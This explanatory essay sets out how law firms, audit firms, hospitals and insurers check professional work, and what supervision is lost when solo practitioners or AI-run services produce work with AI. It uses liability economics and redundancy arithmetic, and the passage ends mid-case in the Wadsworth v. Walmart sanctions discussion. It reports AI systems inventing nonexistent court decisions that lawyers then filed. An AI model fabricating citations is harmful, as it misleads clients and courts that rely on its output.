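# AI-produced professional work without firm-level supervision: law, accounting and medicine

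## How firms, hospitals and insurers check professional work

Lawyers, accountants and doctors sell judgement that the buyer usually cannot assess. A client rarely knows whether a contract clause will hold up, and an investor who reads an audit report cannot redo the audit. In the United States, individual practitioners need a licence, which they can lose, and clients can sue them. Organisations must also run checks of their own, which are called firm-level supervision here. Partners in a law firm must oversee the lawyers who work for them, an audit firm must have a second qualified person review certain audits before it issues a report, and a hospital decides which operations each surgeon may perform on its premises.

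AI systems now draft court briefs, prepare tax returns and propose treatments. They also make some errors that a tired human seldom makes. The best known is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision, statute or quotation that does not exist. In a large organisation, several people would have to miss such an error. A solo practitioner, a licensed professional with no partners or superior, may be the only person who looks for it, and a business that sells an AI system's work directly to the public may employ no professional who could. How much protection is lost in these cases depends on which checks existed to begin with, and those checks differ a good deal among the three professions.

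### Law: the duty to supervise

Each American state regulates its own lawyers. Most base their rules on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes and that has no force until a state adopts it. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of lawyers, and *Do You Have a Minute?* (Washington State Bar News, 2026) identifies three facets of supervision in it. North Dakota's version, *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (North Dakota Courts, 2006), is close to the template and includes useful comments.

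Paragraph (a) requires partners, and other lawyers with similar managerial power, to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that all its lawyers follow the professional rules. The comments give examples, such as procedures for spotting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines, accounting for clients' money and making sure that inexperienced lawyers are supervised. If a forty-lawyer firm lets everyone use a chatbot for legal research and has no policy on checking the results, its managing partners may be in breach of paragraph (a) even before a bad brief goes out, because their duty is to have the measures in place.

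Paragraph (b) requires a lawyer with direct authority over another lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that that lawyer follows the rules. A partner who assigns a motion to a first-year associate and signs it without asking how the associate researched it has likely violated paragraph (b), however good the firm's written policies are.

Paragraph (c) makes a senior lawyer responsible for another lawyer's violation only if the senior lawyer ordered the conduct, knowingly ratified it, or, as a partner or direct supervisor, knew of it in time to avoid or limit the damage and failed to take reasonable action. The comments give the example of a junior who misrepresents something to the other side in a negotiation. A supervisor who knows of the misrepresentation must correct the false impression, as must the junior. A similar case involving AI would be a partner who learns a week before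 the hearing that two cases cited in a filed brief do not exist, and says nothing.

This supervisory duty differs from vicarious liability, the rule that an employer or partnership pays for wrongs its employees or partners commit in their work. Apart from Rule 5.1 and a general rule on assisting misconduct, a lawyer faces no professional discipline for the conduct of a partner or junior. A partner who supervised carefully can therefore avoid discipline even when the firm owes the client money. The comments to Rule 5.1 leave civil liability to other law.

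What counts as "reasonable efforts" depends on the size of the firm. According to the North Dakota comments, informal supervision and periodic review are ordinarily enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers, while a large firm may need more elaborate procedures. The Minnesota State Bar Association says in *Ethics wake-up calls* (2020) that around the turn of the century the state's lawyer-discipline office expected large firms to have policies, procedures and ethics training, but had looser and less defined expectations of small ones. It says expectations have since risen for firms of every size. The State Bar of Arizona says in *ER 5.1 Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests or Are Managers* that a manager who has emailed the firm's policies to everyone must also make sure that they work in practice, with periodic tests or reviews.

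The template also varies by state. In the Ohio Rules of Professional Conduct, paragraphs (a) and (b) of *Rule 5.1* are blank and marked "reserved", which leaves only the narrow duty in paragraph (c).

Rule 5.3 repeats the three-part structure for people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals, investigators and outside contractors. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires managers to have measures giving reasonable assurance that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations, and requires direct supervisors to make reasonable efforts to the same end. The final paragraph of the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) makes the lawyer responsible for conduct that the lawyer ordered, ratified, or knew about in time and failed to remedy. The drafters put the burden on lawyers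 because paralegals have no law licence for a regulator to suspend.

That solution also fits software to some extent. Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, recount that in 2012 the ABA changed the last word of the rule's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance" and added technology-enabled services to the comments. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. The legal-software vendor Vaquill AI, in *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, notes that the committee extended the supervisory duty to outside AI providers but did not itself describe an AI tool as a nonlawyer assistant. Ethics committees in Florida and Texas did make that comparison.

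### Law: the signature on a court filing

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 are enforced through professional discipline, which is slow. Judges can act faster under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, printed with its drafting history in the U.S. Code (2022). It requires at least one lawyer, or the party if there is no lawyer, to sign every pleading, motion and similar paper in a federal civil case. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims and denials have a basis. A brief that relies on an invented case will usually fail the requirement for legal arguments.

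The committee that drafted the 1993 revision called the signer's responsibility "nondelegable", meaning that the signer may hand the work to anyone but remains answerable for it. The signer is not a guarantor, however, because the test is reasonable inquiry and a judge should not apply hindsight. In 1983 the committee listed factors that might bear on reasonableness, including how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on the client for facts, and whether the signer depended on "another member of the bar". A chatbot is not a member of the bar, so relying on one does not obviously fit the list, though the list was never meant to be complete.

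A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction, a penalty for misconduct before the court. It can be a fine, mandatory training, a formal reprimand or a referral to the disciplinary authorities. Through such a referral, an error in one case can threaten a licence. The sanction must be no harsher than needed to deter repetition.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a law firm must share responsibility for a violation by a partner, associate or employee, "absent exceptional circumstances". Before 1993, the rule did not allow this. In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), as summarised by FindLaw, a trial court had fined the signing lawyer's firm, and the Supreme Court held that the rule permitted no such fine. The 1993 committee justified the change by noting that an opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion and then wait 21 days, which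 gives the firm time to withdraw or correct a bad filing without penalty. This argument is weaker when the judge acts without a motion, because there is no waiting period, but the current text does not limit the firm's responsibility to cases where a motion is made.

Joint responsibility gives every partner a financial reason to care what colleagues file. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that drew wide attention to fabricated citations, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty jointly on two lawyers and their firm, according to Vaquill AI. The sum was small for a firm, but the finding was public and named the firm.

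Rule 11 covers papers presented to a court, but not most of the exchange of evidence between the parties. It also does not cover wills, leases or letters of advice. Such work is most of what many lawyers do, and no judge routinely reads it.

### Accounting: second partners and outside inspectors

The heaviest checks in accounting apply to audits, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether an organisation's financial statements present its position fairly. The engagement partner leads the audit and is responsible for it. Junior staff test transactions and record the tests in working papers, which more senior staff review. Before the firm issues the opinion, the partner must be satisfied that the evidence supports it.

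The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator that Congress created in 2002, also requires an engagement quality review for audits of companies whose shares trade publicly. A qualified person outside the audit team reviews the team's main judgements and conclusions, and the firm may not release the report until that person agrees. The reviewer may come from another firm, so an accountant with no suitable partner can still comply.

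Law has no counterpart to this hired second reader. *Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, an article in Attorney at Law Magazine, says that small firms need not hire a third party to ensure compliance, but that a sole practitioner facing a close question would be prudent to ask for an outside opinion.

An audit firm has a quality control system that applies to all its audits, with written policies on independence from clients, which clients to accept, training, staffing, and the firm's own inspection of finished work. Outsiders check whether the system works. Firms that audit private companies generally undergo peer review about every three years, in which accountants from another firm examine the procedures and a selection of completed engagements. The Board's inspectors visit firms that audit listed companies, every year for the largest and at least every three years for the others. These reviews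 happen after the audit report is delivered, so they cannot protect a client whose report was wrong, but they can identify a firm that is habitually wrong. A court is badly placed to do this because it reads one brief at a time.

Everyday accounting is checked far less. A paid preparer must sign a tax return and risks penalties for taking unreasonable positions, but no second accountant has to read the return. A sole practitioner who prepares four hundred returns each spring, much like a solo lawyer, may have no one else check the work.

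### Medicine: privileges and the hospital's own liability

A state medical licence in principle lets a dermatologist perform heart surgery. Hospitals narrow what a doctor may do in two steps. The first is credentialing, in which the hospital verifies the doctor's licence, training, work history and record of claims. The second is privileging, in which it decides what the doctor may do there, sometimes procedure by procedure, and it reviews that decision every two or three years. The hospital must also consult the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. If a hospital restricts a doctor's privileges for more than thirty days over competence or conduct, it must report the restriction to the data bank, where other hospitals will see it when they check the doctor's record.

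Unlike accountants' peer review, hospital peer review uses committees of the hospital's own doctors to examine individual cases, often ones that ended badly. The committees can recommend retraining, monitoring or the loss of privileges. Trainees work under an attending physician who remains responsible for the patient. Rules for nurse practitioners and physician assistants vary by state. Some states require a supervising or collaborating physician, and others let nurse practitioners work independently.

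Liability gives hospitals a financial reason to check doctors' work, as it does for law firms. A hospital is vicariously liable for the negligence of its employees, but many hospital doctors are contractors, which complicates such claims. A hospital can also be liable for its own failures. The case usually cited is Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. A college football player broke his leg, the cast was too tight, and surgeons eventually had to amputate. The court held that a jury could find the hospital itself negligent because its nurses had not checked the circulation in the leg often enough and nobody had insisted on a consultation. After the decision, hospitals could no longer treat the quality of care as solely the doctor's responsibility.

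A hospital's checks apply only to work done there, so a doctor who sees patients and writes prescriptions in a private office does not need a hospital's permission. Health insurers verify doctors' licences and records before admitting them to their networks, but they do not observe consultations.

### Malpractice insurers

Malpractice insurance covers claims that a professional's negligent work caused a loss, so insurers have reason to ask how the work is done. They typically ask lawyers applying for cover about their fields of practice, past claims, and how they track deadlines and check for conflicts of interest. A solo lawyer may have to name a colleague who would take over if the lawyer fell ill. Premiums vary with the risk, so an obstetrician pays more than a psychiatrist. Policies also exclude whole categories of claim, such as those for deliberate fraud, and some insurers have begun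 to consider exclusions for AI.

Liability insurance is the one institutional check that can reach both a solo practitioner and a thousand-lawyer firm using the same application form. The insurer asks its questions once a year, relies on the answers, and doesn't see the brief or tax return until someone makes a claim. In most states, a lawyer may practise without insurance.

### What a solo practitioner lacks and what remains

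The table sets out the organisational layers for someone who practises alone.

| Check | Solo lawyer | Solo accountant | Doctor in a one-person office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader before delivery | None | None for tax returns; an outside reviewer for audits of listed companies | None |
| Procedures that someone else enforces | None | A quality control system, open to outside review, if the practice does audits | None in the office |
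| Inspection of finished work | None of the legal work; some states audit accounts that hold clients' money | Peer review or regulator's inspection if the practice does audits | Only for patients treated at a hospital where the doctor has privileges |
| Organisation that shares liability | None | None | None for office work |
| Insurer's questions | If the lawyer buys cover | If the accountant buys cover | If the doctor buys cover; some states and most hospitals insist on it |

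Professionals who work without a firm's supervision are still personally accountable. A solo lawyer who signs a brief has the same Rule 11 duty as a partner in a large firm. The state can suspend the licence of a lawyer, accountant or doctor, and a client or patient can sue. But nearly all of this accountability comes after the harm and depends on somebody noticing it. Bar regulators mostly act on complaints, and a client who cannot assess legal work will not complain about an error that never surfaces.

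Malpractice suits have a particular weakness as a check on legal work. The plaintiff must prove that they would have won the original case but for the firm's negligence, legal-ethics lawyer Nicole Hyland told the ABA Journal in *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*. A client with a weak case may therefore have no claim even if the firm filed a brief full of invented authorities. Hyland was speaking of firms, but anyone suing a solo lawyer faces the same burden.

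Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, so it has no effect in a one-lawyer office. Rule 5.3 applies if the lawyer has a paralegal or buys outside help, which on the ABA committee's reading includes an AI provider. But the lawyer who must supervise under Rule 5.3 is the same person who wrote the prompt and will sign the brief, so the rule does not add a second reviewer.

### Three ways AI work reaches a client, and three ways to lose a check

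In the most common arrangement, a licensed professional uses AI as a tool. A lawyer asks for a draft or a doctor asks for a summary of the notes, and the result goes out under the professional's name. The professional keeps every personal duty. The ABA's committee called the lawyer "fully responsible" for the work, whatever level of review the lawyer chooses. Colorado has since written into its rules that technology does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities, as Colorado Lawyer reports in *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*.

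Another arrangement is a licensed firm in which AI does most of the work on each matter. The firm takes on clients and owes them professional duties, while a small number of licensed people design the process, check samples or approve the output. Under Model Rule 5.4, nonlawyers may not own a law firm or, with few exceptions, share its fees, so a technology company cannot open such a firm in most states. APRL (2024), an association of over 450 specialists in the law of lawyering, has drafted a revision of that rule. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 apply in full to the lawyers in such a firm, but in practice one lawyer may be responsible for more matters than anyone could read.

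An unlicensed consumer service is a chatbot or document generator that deals with the public directly, with no licensed person responsible for each piece of work. Its customers can turn to contract law, consumer protection or product liability, and a state may prosecute the company for practising a profession without a licence. Bar regulators and medical boards cannot suspend it because it has no licence. Both the licensed AI firm and the consumer service are AI-run services, meaning businesses in which an AI system does most of the professional work.

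Checks can fail to protect the client in any of these arrangements, but they do so in different ways.

- **Absent:** the layer does not exist. No partner reads the solo lawyer's brief, because there is no partner.
- **Unexercised:** the layer exists and nobody uses it. In Smith v. Farwell, a Massachusetts case of 2024 that the ABA Journal describes, a lawyer filed memoranda with fictitious cases and attributed them to an associate and two recent graduates who had not yet passed the bar exam. This office had a senior and juniors, the arrangement that Rule 5.1 presupposes. The judge credited the lawyer's contrition and still ordered him to pay $2,000.
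- **Unowned:** something performs the check, but no person answers for it. A company might run a second AI system to verify the citations that the first one produced. Meyers and Adler, who run a large law firm and its AI governance respectively, observe that an agentic system, one that carries out a chain of steps by itself, has "no license to lose".

A check may work very well even if no one bears the consequences when it fails. Software that looks up each citation in a database of real cases could easily be more reliable than a bored associate. But when no one bears those consequences, there is less incentive to maintain the check, and the client has no one to pursue if it fails.

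The distinction also affects which remedy makes sense. Requiring firms to adopt a review policy does not help a lawyer who has no one to do the reviewing, and an outside reader would make no difference to a partner who already ignores three. Where only software checks the work, neither measure makes a named person responsible for the check.

### One brief in three offices

An AI system might draft an eight-page brief opposing a motion to dismiss in a federal contract dispute. The brief cites twelve decisions, but one of them, an appellate ruling with a plausible description and docket number, does not exist.

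In a large firm, an associate drafts the brief with a tool the firm has approved, under a policy that requires opening every cited case. The partners adopt that policy to comply with Rule 5.1(a). A paralegal checks the citations. The partner in charge reads the brief, as Rule 5.1(b) more or less requires, and signs it under Rule 11. Three people therefore have a chance to find an invented case, and the firm has reason to want them to, since it shares responsibility for any sanction and will have to describe the episode to its insurer. If the opponent finds the case first and serves a motion for sanctions, the firm has 21 days to withdraw the brief. These checks can still fail. The associate may assume that the paralegal will look up the cases, the paralegal may correct only the formatting, and the partner may read only for the argument, so that no one checks whether the cases exist.

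In a solo office, one lawyer writes the prompt, reads the draft, checks the citations and signs. If she opens all twelve cited cases, which would take perhaps an hour, she will find that one is missing. If she is in a hurry, or the draft reads well enough that she trusts it without checking, the next person with any reason to look is opposing counsel. She has the same duty under Rule 11 as a law firm partner, but no colleague to catch the error before she files and no firm to share the fine.

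In a licensed AI firm, one system takes in the documents and drafts the brief, a second checks the citations, and a lawyer approves and signs. For this one filing, the legal position is close to that of a solo lawyer, except that the brief first goes through a check that no person is responsible for. What the lawyer does before signing therefore matters most. Ten minutes with each brief might be enough to click through twelve links, but two minutes would not be.

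The consumer service changes the legal position most. The customer pays, downloads the brief and files it as a party without a lawyer, so Rule 11 requires the customer to sign it and make the same certification a lawyer would. The drafters made some allowance for this by letting judges consider the circumstances of people who represent themselves, and legal training when choosing a sanction. Yet the customer is in one respect worse off than a lawyer's client. A judge may fine an unrepresented party for unfounded legal arguments, but not a represented one, because the drafters thought that responsibility belonged to the lawyer. Rule 11 allows courts to sanction only attorneys, law firms and parties, so a court cannot use it to sanction the company that generated the invented case.

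## Why a second responsible party should catch errors, and when it will not

Punishing whoever made an error is the simplest way to discourage errors, and Rule 11 does roughly that to the person who signs a brief. For about forty years, legal scholars and economists have studied cases where this is not enough and the law works better when it also holds someone else responsible, such as a partner, an employer or an insurer. Most of their arguments concern fraud and accidents, but they apply fairly well, though not in every respect, to a brief that cites an invented case.

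### Gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term gatekeeper liability for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An auditor who refuses to sign a company's accounts can stop a fraud that the auditor neither planned nor profits from. The risk of having to pay for the fraud gives the auditor a reason to refuse.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for using gatekeeper liability. First, the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it. Second, private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak. Third, the gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go. Fourth, legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

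Partner review of an associate's brief easily meets the condition about cost, because looking up a citation takes minutes. An associate who trusted a chatbot is also unlikely to resist review, having nothing to hide, unlike a client who is concealing fraud from an auditor. The weak point is that the wrongdoer has alternatives to review. A federal court filing needs only one lawyer's signature, so a lawyer who dislikes having partners read the work can leave the firm and practise alone. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must have an auditor.

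In Zittrain's summary, Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who turn people away based on a simple test, from chaperones, who know their clients well and influence what they do over time. A supervising partner is a chaperone, while an insurer that declines to cover a lawyer is closer to a bouncer. Solo practitioners encounter a few bouncers but have no chaperone for their work.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, is more sceptical, because gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongs, and they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. Tuch's deeper objection is that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than alternatives such as direct liability for individuals and enterprises, and this is very hard to show. Financial dependence matters less inside a law firm, where the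 partner has power over the associate. It matters a good deal when an AI company pays a lawyer to approve its output, since the company can replace a lawyer who rejects too many drafts.

### What a person stands to lose

Direct penalties often fail because the wrongdoer cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets. An accident with $100,000 of liability is no worse for this person than one with $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

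Let x be the cost of the care a person takes and p(x) the probability of harm, which falls as care rises. Let h be the size of the harm and w the person's wealth. Someone who must pay for any harm, and who is neutral about risk, chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · min(h, w)

The best level of care for everyone together minimises x + p(x)·h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm and h is the size of the harm. A person whose wealth w is at least h chooses this level. If w is smaller than h, the person gains too little from each extra dollar of care and stops too early, where −p′(x)·w = 1 instead of where −p′(x)·h = 1. Someone with very little wealth takes no care at all.

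In an invented example, checking a document costs $400 of a lawyer's time and cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 1% to 0.2%. The check prevents $800 of expected harm, so the lawyer ought to do it. But a lawyer who has only $30,000 to lose skips the check, because it reduces her own expected loss by only $240.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a person pays whenever harm occurs. Malpractice plaintiffs usually have to prove negligence. Shavell found that the shortfall is smaller under a negligence rule, because someone who takes proper care pays nothing. A lawyer with $45,000 would skip the $400 check under strict liability, because it would reduce her expected loss by only $360. She would do it under a negligence rule, because it would eliminate her entire expected loss of $450. MacMinn (2002) notes in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that Shavell's analysis treats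 care as effort rather than a monetary expense, which affects the comparison between the two rules.

Some evidence suggests that w is small for many solo lawyers. *When Lawyers Screw Up* (Levin 2019), a review of Herbert Kritzer and Neil Vidmar's book on malpractice, reports that 41% of solo lawyers in Illinois and 63% in a Texas survey had no malpractice insurance. Some uninsured lawyers also put their assets out of reach, for instance by transferring a home to a spouse. But the median malpractice payment for solo lawyers in Missouri was $24,351, less than the wealth of Shavell's imaginary injurer, so w may well exceed h for a typical paid claim.

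A solo lawyer has a weak incentive to prevent large losses because she cannot pay for them, and a weak incentive to prevent small ones because few people will sue. The experienced malpractice lawyers whom Kritzer and Vidmar interviewed turned away cases with low damages, and the least demanding of them wanted at least $100,000 at stake. The formula can include this if we multiply p(x) by the chance that a victim notices the harm and manages to bring a claim.

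The formula also leaves out non-monetary penalties. Shavell observes that fear of prison may influence people who have too few assets for liability to deter them. For a professional, the nearest equivalent is losing the licence. If L is the expected loss from discipline once an error surfaces, the lawyer minimises x + p(x)·(min(h, w) + L), and L can be large even for someone with no savings. The judgment-proof problem therefore does not imply that solo practitioners are careless. Carelessness is a greater worry with a company that has few assets and no licence, for which L is zero.

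### Adding an employer or an insurer

Vicarious liability makes the firm liable for the author's errors, so w becomes the firm's wealth instead of the author's. If the firm has a million dollars, min(h, w) equals h again and the $400 check is worth $800 to the firm, so the partners have reason to insist on it. Shavell's conditions are that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the author does. A firm that never finds out whether its associates open the cases they cite will pay for their errors without preventing many of them.

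An insurer pays for the harm, h, in return for a premium. If the insurer can observe the policyholder's care, a fair premium for full cover is the expected harm, p(x)·h. The policyholder then minimises x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the premium, and so takes the right level of care. If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium stays the same whatever the policyholder does. A fully insured person then minimises x alone and takes no care. Compulsory full insurance therefore produces either the best or the worst outcome in Shavell's model, depending on whether the insurer can observe care.

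Insurers can verify a safety device more easily than behaviour. An insurer could confirm that a lawyer subscribes to citation-checking software, but it would have trouble confirming that she reads the results.

People with little wealth also have the least reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. A legal requirement to insure would solve this, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would be worthwhile. In law, those kept out could include the solo lawyers whom people of modest means can afford.

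### Insurers as private regulators

Once an insurer has agreed to pay for a lawyer's mistakes, it gains from preventing them. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2013) identify seven insurer activities that can work as regulation: pricing by risk, choosing whom to cover, writing conditions and exclusions into policies, managing claims, offering loss-prevention services, funding research and education, and dealing with public regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue go further in an article for the Cato Institute, arguing that insurers can sometimes regulate better than governments because government regulators have no general advantage in information.

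Several of these tools are weak for someone who works alone. Baker and Swedloff expect insurers to take a "cookie-cutter approach" to solo and very small practices, because a small premium cannot pay for an individual assessment. They also report that insurers most want a law firm to run its own effective peer review. Insurers therefore get much of their influence by encouraging firm-level supervision, which solo practitioners lack.

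Liability insurers do very little about gun violence because their policies usually exclude the claims that might have given them a reason to act. The AI exclusions that some insurers are considering could have the same effect. An insurer would no longer lose money when a lawyer cites an invented case, so it would have no reason to ask how the lawyer checks citations.

Baker and Swedloff were at an early stage of their research and did not claim to know how much insurers change lawyers' conduct. Lawyers may ignore advice about risk or argue their way around it, and large firms may already have all the advice they can use. But Swedloff suggests in *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* that some firms seek their insurers' help, because a malpractice claim causes losses that no policy covers.

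### Disciplining the firm

Rule 5.1 places its duties on individual partners and supervisors, but Schneyer (1991), in *Professional Discipline for Law Firms*, argued that bar regulators should also be able to discipline the firm itself. In 1981–82, more than 80% of the lawyers disciplined in California, Illinois and the District of Columbia practised alone, and none worked in a firm of more than seven lawyers. Schneyer did not think lawyers in larger firms were simply better behaved, because those firms regularly faced civil suits and court sanctions.

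Part of his explanation was that teams make it hard to assign blame. In 1989 the firm Fried, Frank filed a court document that revealed a client's name, which was supposed to stay confidential, and nobody identified the person who had let it through. Several lawyers may work on a frivolous motion without any of them knowing enough to recognise it as frivolous. Even when the evidence points to one lawyer, a court may hesitate to make a scapegoat of someone who did what colleagues would have done.

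Schneyer gave most weight to a firm's policies and procedures, which he called its "ethical infrastructure". Because all the partners share responsibility for maintaining them, sometimes none of them takes it on. If a firm has no procedure for checking AI research, it may be impossible to say which partner should have written one.

In 1996, New York became the first state to apply its ethics rules to law firms (McShea, 2001, *Revisiting Law Firm Discipline*). An ABA commission recommended a similar change to the Model Rules but withdrew the proposal in June 2001. The commission had concluded that disciplinary rules work best when they target individual lawyers, according to Emanuel's *ABA Commission Rejects Law Firm Discipline*. In a response to Schneyer, O'Sullivan (2002) discussed how far firm liability might extend, including to firms whose safeguards gave reasonable assurance that their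 lawyers would comply. In *On Further Reflection*, Schneyer later questioned whether a system that acts only on complaints can secure good management.

When a solo lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, everyone knows who is responsible, which is an advantage over a firm. In an AI-run service, responsibility may be even harder to locate than in a large law firm, because the company that trained the model, the engineers who built the citation checker and the lawyer who approved the brief can each blame the others.

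### Two readers, in numbers

Suppose that an AI system drafts a brief with 20 citations, each with a 2% chance of being fabricated. All the figures in this example are invented. If m is the share of fabrications that get past every check, the share of briefs that still contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02·m)^20

| Who checks | Fabrications that get past (m) | Briefs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
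| Nobody | 100% | 33% |
| The author, who catches 80% | 20% | 7.7% |
| The author, then an equally good and independent reader | 4% | 1.6% |
| The author, then a reader who opens only a fifth of the citations | 16.8% | 6.5% |
| The author, then an equally good reader with the same blind spot | 16% | 6.2% |
| An author who has eased off to 75%, then a reader who opens a fifth | 21% | 8.1% |
| The author, then a database search that misses 1% | 0.2% | 0.08% |

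Most of the benefit comes from the author's own checking, which removes about three-quarters of the bad briefs when done properly. An independent second reader then removes about four-fifths of the rest, but a second reader who opens only four citations out of twenty makes little difference.

The row about a blind spot shows what happens when misses are correlated. Suppose three-quarters of fabrications are crude and every reader spots them, but each reader catches only one in five of the convincing ones. Each reader then catches 80% overall. But the author has already removed all the crude ones, so the second reader sees only convincing fabrications and misses most of them. Two people who judge a citation by whether it sounds right are likely to share this weakness. If they look up each citation instead, it hardly matters how convincing it sounds.

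A database search also does well in the table, again because it does not depend on how plausible the case looks. However, it would not catch a brief that misdescribes a real decision. Someone has to read the case to find that error.

An extra check can also change how people behave. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could make nuclear facilities less secure. One failure may defeat all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers may take more risks because they feel safe. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show the need for careful planning but do not rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards.

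Both sides are partly right about the brief. With a thorough second reader, the brief will be safer than with the author alone, even if the author relaxes a good deal. But if the second reader opens only a fifth of the citations, even a slip by the author from 80% to just below about 76% will make the pair do worse than a diligent author working alone.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested in the laboratory whether people put in less effort when someone else inspects the same material. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched simulated medical images alone, and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, neither group reduced its effort. When they could see the marks, the second inspectors searched for significantly less time, but the pairs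 still found more targets than people working alone.

Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses completed more than 90% of the required double-checks of medication, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the second nurse's signature as "performative at best". Staff were short of time, and some saw no point in rechecking a familiar dose that had been right on an earlier day.

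A partner who receives a finished brief from a trusted associate is in much the same position as the second nurse.

### When drafting becomes cheap

Suppose a lawyer used to spend 19 hours drafting each brief and one hour checking its 20 citations, at three minutes each. In a 40-hour week she finished two briefs, and skipping the checks would have raised her output by about 5%. If AI cuts drafting to one hour, skipping the checks doubles her output, from 20 briefs a week to 40.

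This matters only if the lawyer can sell the extra briefs. A solo lawyer with a fixed number of clients would have more free time and could use some of it to check more carefully. A business that charges a low price per document and depends on volume is more tempted to cut checking.

Supervisors face similar time pressure. A partner with an hour for each brief can look up all 20 citations. If the firm produces five times as many briefs and the partner's hours stay the same, the partner has twelve minutes for each brief, enough to look up four citations. At the rates in the table, one or two of 100 fully reviewed briefs would contain a fabrication, compared with about 33 of 500 partially reviewed briefs. In 1991, Schneyer worried about a milder version of this problem, after the number of associates per partner in New York's ten largest firms had risen from 0.6 in 1950 to nearly 3 in 1985.

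### What to expect

If these theories are roughly right, several things should show up in the evidence.

- Solo practitioners should account for a larger share of fabricated-citation cases than of court filings. The right comparison is with filings, because many lawyers never go to court. If solos appear only in proportion, then either firms seldom use their extra readers or the threat to a solo's licence makes up for the missing colleague.
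- When a firm files an invented case, the record should usually show that the second reader did not open the citation. It would count against this account if many reviewers had looked up each case and still missed the fabrication.
- Reviewers should search less carefully when they receive a polished draft or know that someone has already approved it.
- Insurers should improve lawyers' checking only where they ask about it, can verify the answers and still cover AI-related claims. Solo practitioners should see less of this than large firms.
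- An AI-run service could well make fewer errors per document than a solo practitioner, if its automatic checks work differently from the system that writes the drafts. Human approval should become more superficial as volume grows, unless the service adds reviewers at the same pace.
- The AI-run services that take the least care should be those with few assets, no insurance and no licence to lose. One software fault can harm thousands of customers in the same way, so the total harm can exceed the company's wealth even when each customer's loss is small. A well-capitalised firm with licensed lawyers and insurance has more to lose than most solo practitioners, and might turn out to be more careful.

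## What sanctions orders show about who checked the work

A judge who suspects that a brief cites an invented case usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyers to explain why they should not be sanctioned. They answer in sworn statements and often at a hearing. The resulting ruling, the legal profession's closest equivalent to an accident report, therefore tends to record who drafted the brief, who signed it, who was supposed to read it and what that person did.

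In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT. He could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without looking up the cases it cited. Opposing counsel could not find the cases, and nearly three months passed before the two lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had supplied them. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc.* (2025), Judge Kelly Rankin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming noted that the *Mata* lawyers' firm had only limited access to a legal database. The lawyers in *Wadsworth* had made the same mistake at a much richer firm.

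### Large firms

Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at the richer firm, Morgan & Morgan, drafted a set of pretrial motions, uploaded them to the firm's in-house AI platform and asked it to add Wyoming case law. Eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. His supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, had suggested one of the arguments but apparently never received the draft. Neither did Taly Goody, the local counsel (a lawyer admitted in the state who sponsors out-of-state colleagues so they can appear there). The motions still carried both of their electronic signatures.

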